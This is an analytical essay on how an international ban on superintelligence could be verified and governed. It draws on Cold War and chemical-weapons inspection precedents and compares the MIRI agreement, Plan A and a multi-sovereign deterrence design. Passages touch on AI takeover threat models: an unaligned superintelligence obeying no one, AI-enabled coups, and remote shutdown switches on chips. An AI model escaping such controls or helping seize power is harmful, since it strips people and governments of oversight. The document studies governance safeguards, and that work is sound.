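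Sovereignty probably wasn't the main reason the Baruch Plan failed. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* discusses documents from Stalin's files showing that in November 1946 he approved a Soviet proposal for permanent international inspection bodies. But he had been running a crash program to build a bomb since August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. The Americans kept making bombs and had not promised a date for stopping. Better inspection terms would not have changed what either government wanted, and they would not save a ban on superintelligence if Washington or Beijing wanted superintelligence more than it feared it.

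### Thirty foreigners at the factory gate

The two superpowers accepted each other's inspectors four decades later, on much narrower terms. In the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, they agreed to eliminate a class of land-based missiles. From July 1988, each could station up to 30 inspectors at one plant on the other's territory, around the clock, for up to 13 years. The inspectors could watch the gates and patrol the fence but could not enter the plant, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*.

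The Americans went to Votkinsk, a closed Soviet city of 100,000 people. Its plant had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still assembled the SS-25, which was legal. The two missiles had similar first stages and traveled in similar canisters and railcars, but the second stage of the SS-25 was 20 centimeters longer. Inspectors measured any railcar large enough to hold an SS-20 and, once the equipment was working, X-rayed its missile. Eight times a year, they could also have a canister opened and look inside.

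The Soviet inspectors went to Magna, Utah, where a private company, Hercules, made rocket motors. The American government put a nine-foot double fence around 185 acres of the factory, which 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left each week. The inspectors watched every vehicle leave, but they could examine only cargo big enough to be the first stage of a Pershing II missile. At first they checked the cargo's size with a tape measure and a measuring rod.

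Both governments restricted the inspectors far more than the inspectors restricted anyone else. An American nurse at Votkinsk described 30 people living on about 2.5 acres who had to ask a day in advance to go out, were often refused, and always had an escort. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet team in Utah gave talks to local clubs and went to sports events but could not visit private homes. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported after the first year that neither side had caught an inspector doing anything illegal.

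The most serious dispute was over the X-ray machine. In March 1990, Soviet officials at Votkinsk said they had not yet agreed that the machine was ready for use, and sent three railcars carrying missiles out of the plant without letting the Americans scan them. The American commander photographed the first one and had its canister opened. Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, experts from both countries spent five days at the plant, and the machine was running by the end of the month. Compromise was easy partly because a few unscanned missiles could not have changed the outcome of the Cold War.

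Monitoring at Votkinsk ended on schedule in May 2001. The United States later accused Russia of testing a missile banned by the INF Treaty and left the treaty in 2019. Inspectors at one factory gate could not have prevented Russia from developing such a missile, since it could build one somewhere else.

### Counting warheads without seeing them

The larger treaties on long-range nuclear weapons relied on short visits. START I, signed in 1991, allowed 28 short-notice inspections a year, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. New START, which replaced it in 2011, allowed 18, with ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones.

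Supporters denied that this system was weaker. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quoted Admiral Mike Mullen, then America's top military officer, as saying there would be "almost twice as many inspections per facility" as before. By a simple count, the rate rose only from 0.4 inspections per site under START I (28 for 70 sites) to about 0.5 under New START (18 for 35 Russian sites). Mullen's figure is right only if each of the ten New START visits to deployed weapons counts as two. The reason for counting them that way is that inspectors could collect in one visit information that had previously taken two.

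Inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, but the host first covered the warheads to hide their design. Each government could still check that the other was obeying the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads.

Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In early 2023, Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty and demanded that the United States stop supporting Ukraine. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep observing the main limits informally, but the United States had not replied, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026). Talks on a replacement had not begun by late September, when the Kremlin's spokesman said they should have started "yesterday", according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp,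 2026).

New START did no lasting damage to Russian sovereignty. Russia stopped inspections when it wanted to, and the main penalty was that the United States stopped sharing information too. Based on satellites and other intelligence, American officials thought Russia stayed close to the limits anyway, though it might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number in 2024. A few extra warheads hardly matter when each side has more than a thousand, but a single violation of a ban on superintelligence could matter enormously.

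The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* considers it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will work on one another's territory anytime soon. It suggests a future treaty that relies on satellites and other remote sensing to count missile launchers and bombers. This would be less intrusive, but it would work poorly for AI because satellites can find a large data center but can't detect what its chips are calculating. *The Aftermath* also notes that China suspended nuclear talks with the United States in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions. If an AI agreement depended on inspections by those two countries, an unrelated dispute could interrupt them.

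### Reactors, and the search for undeclared ones

Civilian nuclear inspections reach more countries. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, countries that promise not to acquire nuclear weapons let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they are not diverting nuclear material to make bombs. For two decades, inspectors mostly measured material at sites governments had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had been secretly working on a bomb, partly in buildings near those they had been visiting.

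The IAEA responded in 1997 by approving the Additional Protocol, a stronger agreement. Governments that accept it must declare much more, including factories that make centrifuge parts and some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit suspicious places with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice for another building on a site they are already visiting. They can also swab surfaces for traces of uranium or plutonium. But they are not allowed to check all the declared information systematically. The host government can also use managed access, which limits what inspectors see to protect commercial or security secrets while still letting them answer the question that prompted the visit.

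About 140 countries have brought the IAEA's Additional Protocol into force, but no one can force them to keep it. Iran began applying it in 2016 and stopped in 2021. North Korea refused a special inspection of two suspected waste sites in 1993, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

The system is also unequal. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five nuclear powers it recognizes to accept inspections. The United States has an Additional Protocol but can exclude from it anything of direct significance to national security. An AI agreement could not copy this arrangement, because the United States and China are the countries where inspections would matter most. The lighter checks that MIRI would allow at military and intelligence data centers are a smaller exemption of the same kind.

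### Inspecting private chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the closest precedent for inspecting ordinary companies. Its 193 members have renounced chemical weapons, but many of the ingredients are also used to make products such as pesticides, plastics and ink. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) therefore visit private factories that have never been involved with weapons.

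The convention sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 covers nerve agents and other substances with hardly any peaceful use. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses, and industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities. The terms of a visit depend on the danger:

| Inspection | Notice | Longest visit |
|---|---|---|
| Routine, Schedule 2 plant | 48 hours | 4 days |
| Routine, Schedule 3 or other organic chemical plant | 5 days | 1 day |
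| Challenge inspection of any site | 12 hours before inspectors reach the country, then up to 108 hours before they enter the site | 3.5 days |

The OPCW carries out around 240 industrial inspections a year, and roughly 5,000 plants are eligible. At that rate, it would visit an average plant about once every 20 years, although it visits the riskiest plants much more often. Most chemical companies therefore experience the convention mainly as paperwork.

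Under the rules for managed access, a host facing a challenge inspection can remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit chemical tests to checking whether a listed substance is present. It can also let inspectors pick some buildings at random instead of searching all of them. But a host that restricts access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors some other way.

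Challenge inspections were meant to catch cheating at undeclared sites. Any OPCW member can demand one anywhere on another member's territory, and the accused country has no right to refuse. The OPCW's governing council can stop a frivolous request only if three quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. No country has ever requested one. A government that did would have to reveal its suspicions, might find nothing, and could expect the accused country to demand an inspection in return. The power may still deter some cheating, but nobody knows whether it would work in practice.

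Some supporters of an AI ban want faster inspections. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which is separate from the MIRI agreement and was published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would require a country to admit inspectors within 24 hours. In the meantime, inspectors could search people and vehicles leaving the site. Each country would receive at most 20 challenge inspections a year. A majority of the treaty's council would have to approve each one, whereas a chemical inspection goes ahead unless a large majority objects. The accused country would also have to approve the inspectors, in advance if possible. On paper, an AI inspection would be harder to start than a chemical one, but the country being inspected would have less time to hide anything.

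### What happens if the owner says no?

A government can give up some of its own secrecy by treaty, but in the United States a treaty can't remove citizens' protection from unreasonable searches. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires a host country to give inspectors the greatest possible access, but lets it take into account its constitutional obligations on property rights and searches.

Congress spelled out what this meant in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. Officials must first ask the owner's permission, and the owner can refuse "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses a routine inspection, officials need an administrative warrant. A judge can issue one without evidence of wrongdoing if officials show that they chose the site by fair and neutral rules. For a challenge inspection, they need a criminal warrant, which requires probable cause to believe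 that inspectors will find evidence of a crime.

The law gives American companies other protections. They can sue the United States government if inspectors take their property or disclose their trade secrets. Samples may not leave the country for testing. The president can also block any inspection that might threaten national security, even though the convention gives no right to refuse a challenge inspection. If every country copied that exception, challenge inspections would be worthless against governments. The United States therefore protected its sovereignty partly by weakening a treaty it wanted others to obey.

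A treaty can reach people its negotiators never had in mind, as happened under the criminal part of the same law. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, discovered that her husband had made her friend pregnant. She put irritating chemicals on the friend's car, mailbox and doorknob at least 24 times, and the friend burned her thumb slightly. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon, and a judge sentenced her to six years in prison.

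In *Bond v. United States* (2014), all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that Bond's chemical weapons conviction could not stand. Six of them held that Congress had not clearly intended a law about chemical warfare to cover a local assault. They did not decide how far Congress can go in carrying out a treaty. The Court stopped this instance of function creep, but only seven years after Bond's arrest. The case suggests that Congress would have to define AI offenses carefully, since prosecutors may apply a law as broadly as its wording permits.

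### Iraq

Iraq is the best example for critics of inspections. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs and its longer-range missiles. Inspectors from the IAEA and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), could go anywhere at any time without a warrant or a quota. Sanctions stayed in place until Iraq complied, and the United States and Britain were ready to bomb it if it didn't. In September 1991, Iraqi troops surrounded inspectors in a Baghdad parking lot for four days because the inspectors refused to give back documents about the nuclear program.

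The inspections in Iraq achieved more than most peaceful ones. Inspectors supervised the destruction of dozens of missiles and tens of thousands of chemical munitions. After the American-led invasion of 2003, investigators concluded that Iraq had no remaining stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction, which shows that an inspected country can disarm and still not convince its enemies.

The inspections were also a cover for espionage. American newspapers reported in early 1999 that American intelligence had used UNSCOM's equipment to listen to Iraqi military communications, including some unrelated to banned weapons. Scott Ritter, a chief inspector who resigned in 1998, later accused the United States of using the inspections to spy on Saddam Hussein's government. The Federation of American Scientists lists Ritter among the young officers who had organized the equipment for Votkinsk, where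 inspections were more orderly.

UNSCOM had no intelligence service of its own, so it had to borrow much of its technology and many of its experts from governments. An AI inspectorate would have the same problem at first. MIRI expects the intelligence agencies of member states to help find hidden chips, and those agencies would be interested in much more than chips. The INF arrangements avoided this danger by keeping inspectors outside the plant and letting both sides approve the equipment. Iraq had no comparable bargaining power, so its experience is better evidence of what victors can do to a defeated country than of what China or the United States would agree to.

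### Why germs have no inspectors

Governments have also refused inspections to protect companies. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned germ weapons but created no inspectorate. The Soviet Union signed it and then built the largest biological weapons program in history, whose existence Russia admitted in 1992. Negotiators spent more than six years on a protocol that would have required governments to declare certain laboratories and accept visits to them.

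The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the negotiations collapsed. American officials argued that visits would endanger biodefense work and drug companies' trade secrets and probably wouldn't catch a determined cheat. Someone can grow a dangerous microbe in ordinary equipment and destroy the evidence before inspectors arrive, whereas a missile plant is hard to hide. The United States had accepted visits to chemical plants four years earlier, so it didn't oppose all inspections of private industry.

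AI companies could make a similar argument, and their secrets may be easier to steal. Someone who copies a model's weights has the finished product, while an inspector who sees part of a drug factory still has to reproduce the drug. But a data center leaves more evidence than a fermenter. It uses a lot of electricity and contains chips with serial numbers, and its operators can't multiply those chips overnight the way a fermenter can grow a large culture from a single vial.

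### What carries over to AI chips?

Portal monitoring would suit chip factories better than data centers. A missile has to leave a plant by road or rail, but someone can copy a trained model out of a data center over a cable. Guards at the gate could track the chips inside but couldn't tell what the chips were doing. MIRI therefore wants inspectors to start with ongoing physical access to the chips, which is deeper access than the Americans had at Votkinsk.

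Managed access is harder to arrange for the same reason. An operator can put a sheet over a machine in a chemical plant without hiding the pipes that inspectors want to sample, but in a data center the secrets and the evidence of a forbidden training run are on the same chips. Engineers would need the hashes and sealed computers discussed earlier to protect those secrets during an inspection, as covers did for warheads, and that equipment is not ready.

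The tentative draft treaty shows how far inspectors might go without such equipment. Before any training run large enough to be reported but too small to be banned, the government would have to give the treaty's agency all the training code and supervised access to the data. The agency could later ask for a copy of the finished model. The equivalent under New START would have been giving Russia a warhead. The agency would promise to keep this information confidential, but in 1946 even supporters of international control worried about leaks. Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed just to discuss its plan could save a capable country up to a year on a five-year bomb program.

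Most of the people with secrets in a data center would be customers of the cloud company that owns it. When OPCW inspectors visit a factory, the company whose secrets are at risk has a representative present, but a cloud company's customers would not be there to object or even know about the visit. Past arms inspections offer little guidance because they mostly dealt with state arsenals or factories that made one kind of product. An AI agreement would have to give customers some protection, for example by forbidding inspectors to read their data without a separate warrant.

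American courts have never ruled on foreign inspectors who stay in a private building permanently. The warrants in the chemical weapons law cover visits of a few days. Federal inspectors do work full-time at nuclear power plants and slaughterhouses, so permanent monitoring of a business isn't unconstitutional in itself. But the Supreme Court has been reluctant to widen the exception that lets officials search closely regulated businesses without a warrant. In 2015 it said it had recognized only four such industries (liquor, guns, mining and junkyards) and refused to add hotels. An inspection law would be more likely to survive a court challenge if Congress licensed large data centers and made inspection a condition of the license.

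Staffing would be a bigger problem than it was in the Cold War. If each of 1,000 data centers needed 30 inspectors, as the gate at Votkinsk did, the world would need 30,000. The IAEA has a few hundred. Cameras and tamper-proof seals would reduce the number, as they do at reactors, and so would moving the chips into fewer buildings. Inspections would have to be far more frequent than at a low-risk chemical plant, which might be visited once in 20 years, because an illegal training run could be over in days.

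China has never accepted limits on its nuclear arsenal, but it admits OPCW inspectors to its chemical plants and has had an Additional Protocol with the IAEA since 2002. International inspectors have thus worked in both the United States and China, the two countries that matter most for AI, although neither has given them access to its most important military secrets. If AI becomes as central to national power as nuclear weapons are, both governments will be tempted to guard their best data centers as closely as missile bases.

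A ban would also need a way to deal with a government that stops cooperating. Switching off chips that inspectors can't monitor is a sensible rule for a cooperative country, but a government that had expelled the inspectors could turn the chips back on unseen. Other members would then have to choose between sanctions, an attack, and the sort of tolerance the United States showed Russia after 2023. They could force inspections on a weak country, as the Security Council did to Iraq, but nobody could do that to the United States or China.

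## Who would control the enforcers?

Under the MIRI agreement, the United States and China would set policy, approve inspections and decide the budget through an Executive Council. They are also the two countries that nobody could force to accept inspections. Under Plan A, governments would bargain over each kind of AI research they disagreed about. A third design would create something closer to a world authority for AI. All three do more to stop governments from cheating one another than to stop a government from using its new powers against its own citizens.

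### The MIRI agreement has two voters

Under MIRI's draft, the Council would appoint the technical body's Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once, and could dismiss them early. Either government could veto any of the technical body's decisions. The Council could invite other countries to join its debates without a vote. It could also admit new members, but MIRI leaves governments to negotiate who those would be.

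| Decision | Who would have to agree |
|---|---|
| Inspecting a suspected secret site | The United States and China |
| Ruling that a member has broken the agreement | The United States and China |
| Keeping an emergency change to the training limits | The United States and China |
| Amending the agreement | The United States and China |
| Attacking a suspected superintelligence project | Any one member |

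The unanimity requirement protects the two governments from each other. China could block a surprise inspection of a Chinese site, and the voting rules wouldn't require it to abstain. This weakens a treaty that has to catch every violator, because each of the two countries most able to build superintelligence could block surprise inspections of its own sites. MIRI expects the two countries' intelligence agencies to make up for the blocked inspections. Other members would have much less protection. They could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but the Council could ignore them and rewrite the agreement without their consent.

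The rule on attacks is far looser. A member could attack alone after trying peaceful measures, or without trying them in an emergency. Under the draft, anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is presumed to be aiming at superintelligence, so the attacker wouldn't have to prove what the project was for. The attacker would have to publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it would stop. It could not annex territory or use the attack as a pretext for overthrowing a government, and other members would promise not to retaliate. The Council would review the attack afterward, but the United States or China could presumably veto a finding against itself.

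*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defends enforcement by a coalition of great powers. It argues that leaders who understood the danger would want to join, and that the rest wouldn't dare defy the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and Britain together. If a country did, the coalition could use limited military force, as the United States did against Iran's nuclear program in June 2025. Such a coalition could probably stop a small country, but this kind of enforcement is uneven, since Iran could not have done the same to the United States.

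The agreement would not create a world government. The technical body would have no army or spy agency, and MIRI says the draft centralizes only the few functions that have to be central. For the United States and China, it would be a joint inspectorate, but to other countries it would look more like a cartel of two great powers. Leaving the agreement would not free a country such as Brazil from the ban. The country would first have to give up or disable its large AI clusters and chip-making equipment, and members could still attack it if they had evidence that it was building superintelligence.

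### Plan A leaves disputes to bargaining

Plan A's governing body is a group of countries called the Consortium. To illustrate how it would settle a disagreement, the AI Futures Project imagines one in 2031. A Chinese company finds a promising way to make AI learn on the job. Since companies have to publish their research, the rest of the world quickly notices. Chinese regulators see no problem, but American regulators want a ban, because testing a model before release is of little use if it can pick up new abilities later. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and shout at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. In general, the Consortium bans whatever most countries think is unsafe, with their opinions weighted "by bargaining clout".

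In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, 1a3orn argues that Plan A is only half of a deal. Governments usually sign agreements so that something other than raw power will settle their disputes, as the World Trade Organization's procedures are supposed to do. Plan A would make each side's research visible and its computers vulnerable, but has no rules for deciding what to forbid. 1a3orn suspects that no rule could satisfy both governments. If only they voted, they could deadlock, and if others voted too, neither would want to give a third country the deciding vote.

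1a3orn also sees no reason to expect a body governed by bargaining power to decide wisely. In the scenario, the Consortium keeps publicly released AI bad at AI research, extends inspections to robots and pauses development at the right moment. The plan doesn't explain why powerful governments would choose these policies. 1a3orn couldn't tell whether democracies' influence in the Consortium was a prediction or a hope, since China would object to any system in which democracies could outvote it.

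Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the AI Futures Project had debated how much structure to include and thought it had made the right choice. He invited 1a3orn to propose something better, and said that even open research and case-by-case bargaining would be a big improvement on the present situation.

The missing procedure is a real gap, but adding a formal one might not help as much as 1a3orn expects. The WTO's appeals body stopped working in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. The MIRI agreement's voting rule also produces a decision only when Washington and Beijing agree. A procedure can still change what happens when they disagree. The MIRI agreement would keep the existing limits in place, whereas under Plan A a country could presumably go ahead with disputed research until another country made a convincing threat. Plan A could avoid some of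 these crises by letting either government suspend a new method for a month while outside experts examined it.

Plan A is therefore closer to a permanent negotiation among great powers than to a world government. National regulators would do most of the daily enforcement, and other countries would use equipment in the data centers to check on them.

### Each side could disable the other's chips

Plan A discourages the two governments from abandoning the deal by letting each destroy the other's AI computing. Each would install shutdown devices in the other's facilities, and some of the newest computers would be in places the other could reach, including data centers in Canada and Mongolia. If one government disabled its rival's chips, the rival could do the same in return. MIRI mentions similar "killswitches" as an option but leaves them out of its draft.

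1a3orn thinks senior officials would be reluctant to sign this because it would definitely give an enemy the ability to cripple their economy from the first day, while the danger that AI might someday overwhelm them is uncertain. The enemy might also use that ability for reasons unrelated to AI. Suppose, for illustration, that losing all advanced AI would shrink the American economy by 30 per cent and the Chinese economy by 10 per cent. China would then be poorer but stronger relative to the United States. China, in turn, would have to worry about an unstable American president.

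Nuclear deterrence has an advantage because radar can detect incoming missiles, whereas experts might disagree about whether a training method violates Plan A. 1a3orn compares this to a nuclear standoff in which a quarrelsome panel had to decide whether anyone had launched. A government might then respond to a violation that never happened, or hesitate to respond to a real one.

The switches would also do little to protect ordinary citizens from their own governments. The United States would be unlikely to shut down much of the world's computing because China had arrested a journalist. If a government could use the same equipment to halt chips on its own territory, it could silence a company without first getting a court's approval.

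### Letting a minority pull the plug

A design called multi-sovereign deterrence tries to divide this power among many more countries. It would let development continue under supervision, so it isn't a ban. An international organization would gather most of the world's advanced computing at a few remote sites and control the development of the most powerful AI there. The design is based on the European Coal and Steel Community, which put the coal and steel industries of former enemies under a common authority in the 1950s. A parliament could dismiss the organization's executive, and the organization could use advanced AI only for limited purposes, such as making AI safer and improving defenses against cyberattacks and disease.

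The organization could punish a country by cutting off its access to AI. Member states would have separate powers in case the organization misused its own. A minority of them, perhaps 30 per cent, could switch off the computers remotely without the organization's approval. As a last resort, a country with suitable missiles could bomb the computer sites, which would be far from cities for this reason.

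With 100 members, 30 could stop a project that the other 70 supported, so a corrupt majority would find it hard to protect it. Under the MIRI agreement, by contrast, a single Council member could block an inspection. But a low threshold would also let those 30 countries threaten a shutdown to win a trade dispute. Raising the threshold above half, which the design allows, would make blackmail harder but would again let a majority shield a dangerous project, and countries without missiles would have no last resort.

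This is the closest of the three designs to a world government, although its authority would cover only AI. It would also involve the most surveillance, since the organization would monitor everything that passed between AI systems and the outside world. Thirty governments with access to an off switch might hold one another accountable, but their citizens would not have access to it.

### Krier's case against empowering the state

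In criticism quoted in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, Krier argues that the AI Futures Project worries about companies seizing power but underestimates what governments do with it. He grants that commercial monopolies are bad, but says most of history's horrors depended on the machinery of the state. Plan A would give governments taps on data center networks, the ability to shut down 90 per cent of the computing used for training, and a say over which research can continue. Krier calls these "the very structures needed for deep repression and control".

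Krier's main complaint is that verification would catch cheating but not abuse. A government could obey every limit on training, pass every inspection and still use the taps to find its critics. The plan has an appendix on the concentration of power, but he didn't find it persuasive. He thinks taking power away from companies doesn't solve the problem if the state then holds it.

Krier would prefer many competing institutions that learn by trial and error, with precautionary rules for a few dangers such as biological weapons. This would give an aspiring dictator fewer tools, but it would also leave no obvious way to stop a company on the verge of superintelligence. Krier has less reason to want such a safeguard because he doubts that superintelligence will arrive as a sudden, uncontrollable leap.

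The AI Futures Project answered that governments already have most of this power. An American president can use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing private industry in the national interest, to take over a company, or can destroy its income by restricting exports of its models. The temporary ban on Claude Fable supports this claim. The group also denied that it wanted a central planner. Under its plan, private companies would still develop AI, and regulators would enforce several of the limits with tradable permits, which one of the plan's authors called the most libertarian way to regulate.

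The group also thinks publication would make it harder for governments to bully companies, because officials can currently block a model without the public learning whether it was more dangerous than competing models.

One reader pointed out that a government that uses emergency powers against a company loses a lot of political capital and may lose in court. This is a good reply to the claim that Plan A gives governments no new power. A president who has to seize a company in public, over its lawyers' objections, is much weaker than one who already has equipment in its data centers. Plan A's transparency would offset some of that added power in countries where voters and judges can punish officials. Krier asked whether Plan A was written with knowledge of how the Chinese state works, since it assumes the Chinese public will see what regulators are doing and why. The response to Krier explained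 why China might want a deal but didn't answer that question.

### Would governments keep only the parts they like?

The commenter who asked why governments would keep Plan A's privacy promise also argued that every plan that controls AI and protects the public from its government has a similar version without the protection. Governments carrying out the first version would always benefit from switching to the second, the commenter argued, and they could agree with one another to switch. The commenter thought only the stricter Plan S could avoid this, unless voters understood the issue very well and rejected any politician who wanted the version without protection. The commenter was extremely pessimistic about voters doing so.

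Kokotajlo agreed that AI tends to concentrate power and that this would be very hard to resist, but he thought Plan A did about as well as any available plan, except perhaps Plan S.

The commenter's argument is too strong, because it would apply to almost any law that gives officials new powers, and democracies sometimes keep the safeguards in such laws. But it suggests judging each safeguard by whether the governments need it for their own protection. China would insist on inspecting American data centers because it doesn't trust the United States, but it would have no such reason to care whether Americans' conversations stayed private. Publishing research falls in between, since each government would want to see the other's work but they could exchange it secretly.

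### Good enforcement in China could make abuse easier

ControlAI has proposed a 20-year ban on superintelligence that national regulators would enforce with "adequate independence" from politicians. Chinese regulators don't have this independence. They tend to enforce AI rules in bursts when the Communist Party makes an issue a priority, and they face pressure from ministries, local governments and companies the state favors.

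Local officials could be a particular problem, because their careers depend partly on economic growth. When China tried to clean up its air between 2013 and 2017, governments in the industrial provinces of Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment to protect their factories. They stopped only after Beijing sent its own inspectors. A province that had attracted a large AI company might likewise delay an inspection or help the company with its paperwork.

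China's civilian nuclear industry is a more encouraging example. Its regulators work inside ministries that the Party controls, yet they cooperate with international inspectors, and the system has worked fairly well. An AI treaty could therefore require competent officials and physical evidence instead of political independence. Beijing could send central teams around uncooperative provinces, and existing Party committees inside technology companies could report illegal training.

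These measures would make a ban more effective, but they would also increase the Party's control over companies and provinces. A committee that reports illegal training runs can also report disloyal engineers. Friedman criticizes Plan A for ignoring the possibility that AI will further concentrate power in the Chinese Party-state. Foreign governments might not object, because a strong central authority would be easier to hold to the deal.

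### Narrow laws and independent courts

MIRI suggests three ways to prevent governments from misusing the agreement at home: control by several countries, narrowly written powers, and transparency. It lists them in a single sentence without details.

Narrow powers are a good idea, but the draft shows how hard they are to write. MIRI admits that its definition of AI may be too broad and needs refining to clearly exclude things like spellcheckers. But a tighter definition might encourage developers to invent a kind of AI that it didn't cover. Domestic laws could at least make it a crime for officials to use chip records for anything except enforcing the ban. In the United States, somebody could sue if officials ignored this restriction, but in an authoritarian state, the leaders who wrote it could reinterpret it whenever they liked.

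American courts are a stronger protection than anything in either plan. Friedman argues that Plan A treats the United States as if a president could reorganize the AI industry by decree, even though private companies own the data centers, Congress passes the laws and controls the money, judges hear property and constitutional claims, and formal treaties need the Senate's consent. Friedman raises these as obstacles to adopting Plan A, but they would also make the plan harder to abuse.

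The AI Futures Project has suggested using courts as a backstop when a regulator does a bad job. Krier replied that this already exists and is called judicial review. But someone in China who has a serious political dispute with the Communist Party has no meaningful judicial review, because the Party controls the courts.

The MIRI agreement also gives no role to any international court. A member with a complaint would get an acknowledgment within 36 hours and an explanation within five days, and could then appeal to the Executive Council. MIRI modeled this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the convention also encourages members to take suitable cases to the International Court of Justice. Adding the court would let smaller countries appeal to a body other than the two governments they might be complaining about. It would not help individuals, since only states can bring cases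 there.

### Rival inspectors and public records

Rival inspectors are the safeguard most likely to work in an authoritarian state, because they don't depend on its courts, newspapers or elections. Under the MIRI agreement, the United States and China would each run its own verification effort. The technical body would have to share everything it learned with both, so neither could persuade it to hide a violation.

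But the inspectors would be looking for hidden chips and forbidden research. If they discovered that Chinese police were using declared chips to track dissidents, that would not violate the treaty. They might not want to report it, since their own government could be doing something similar. A treaty could ban political surveillance too, but it is hard to imagine China signing that, and the United States might not either.

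Sharing everything with both governments also puts whistleblowers at risk. Under the draft, the technical body may reveal their identities only when strictly necessary, but it may not withhold any information from the United States or China. If a Chinese engineer gave a name when reporting an illegal Chinese project, the two rules would conflict, and Beijing could demand the report. Anonymous reporting, which the draft permits, would reduce the risk, though the details of a report might still identify its source. Before anyone relied on the confidentiality rule, the draft would need an explicit exception to the sharing rule for whistleblowers.

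Public records would be more useful to people outside China than to people inside it. If Chinese research appeared on servers abroad, foreign scientists could look for violations even if China later deleted its own copies. Chinese citizens might be unable to read those scientists' criticism, or might risk arrest for repeating it. Plan A would publish how companies train AI, but publishing a log of each time officials searched user data or switched off a company's chips would do more to expose abuse.

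The MIRI agreement promises the public much less information than Plan A. The Director-General could release detailed information about AI tests if doing so might be necessary to reduce the risk of extinction. Reports on interviews with researchers would go to the Executive Council, with sensitive details removed as far as possible. Some secrecy is sensible, because a public report could reveal how to evade the limits. But the technical body could still publish how many people it has interviewed, how many complaints it has received and how often it has found nothing.

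### Who could end the ban?

The MIRI agreement has no expiry date. The Council would hold its first review conference after three years, but the conference could not end the agreement, and the rules would continue by default. With an expiry date, governments would have to make a new case for any powers they wanted to keep. The American phone records program ended partly because Congress faced such a deadline.

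An expiry date could also be dangerous. A country that expected the ban to end in 2036 could spend 2035 preparing to race ahead as soon as it did. Governments could reduce this risk by letting only some powers expire. The limits on training could continue until members voted to lift them, while permission to interview researchers or search customer records would lapse every two years unless legislatures renewed it. In an authoritarian state, an expiry date would reliably remove foreign inspectors, who could not easily stay without permission, but it would not make the state give up its own registers of chips and researchers.

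Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that Plan A's authors don't think people can prevent superintelligence forever, so the plan is designed to end. That makes a permanent control system less likely than under an open-ended ban, although two governments that profit from the arrangement could find reasons to extend it.

MIRI would rather lift its ban when certain conditions are met. It suggests that researchers should have a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment (making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend) and should agree on which methods work for superintelligence. It also suggests strong controls on misuse and a cautious, internationally monitored project to build the technology. Leaders might add conditions on unemployment, war or the concentration of power. These conditions appear in MIRI's commentary but not in the treaty, and MIRI says the details are still open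 to debate.

Each added condition would give a government another reason to keep the ban. Either the United States or China could say that unemployment was still too high and refuse to change the rules. Whichever was further behind in AI would have an obvious motive to do so. The treaty could require independent scientists to report every year on whether each condition had been met, and require the Council to respond publicly. The ban should probably not end automatically when the scientists report that the conditions have been met, because a mistaken report could then be fatal.

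The reports would also have to come from scientists who could safely disagree with their governments. A Chinese researcher who thought the ban should end, or that it was hiding a state project, might not be free to say so. An American researcher would have more legal protection, but might still depend on the government for access to the only computers large enough to test the claim.

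## Would power be more concentrated without a ban?

Supporters of a ban argue that the people who built superintelligence would have far more power than the inspectors enforcing it. MIRI concedes that governments could abuse the centralized data centers and the monitoring in its draft, but argues that the present path "carries far greater authoritarianism risk". A private company, possibly working with government agencies, would probably build the first superintelligence with little public oversight. If the company managed to align it, "perhaps 1-10 individuals" would control the most powerful technology in the world.

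MIRI doesn't explain where that number comes from. It presumably counts a chief executive, a few colleagues and perhaps some officials. The argument is also in tension with MIRI's main fear, that nobody will know how to align a superintelligence. If nobody does, the superintelligence would obey no one, so it would hardly matter who owned it. The risk of dictatorship therefore matters most to people who are more optimistic about alignment than MIRI is, and they have fewer other reasons to want a ban.

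### Taking power without followers

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives the fullest account of how a few people could seize a country this way. It starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. In the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, the two most senior officials in the US Justice Department left their posts rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. Soldiers have often declined to join coups.

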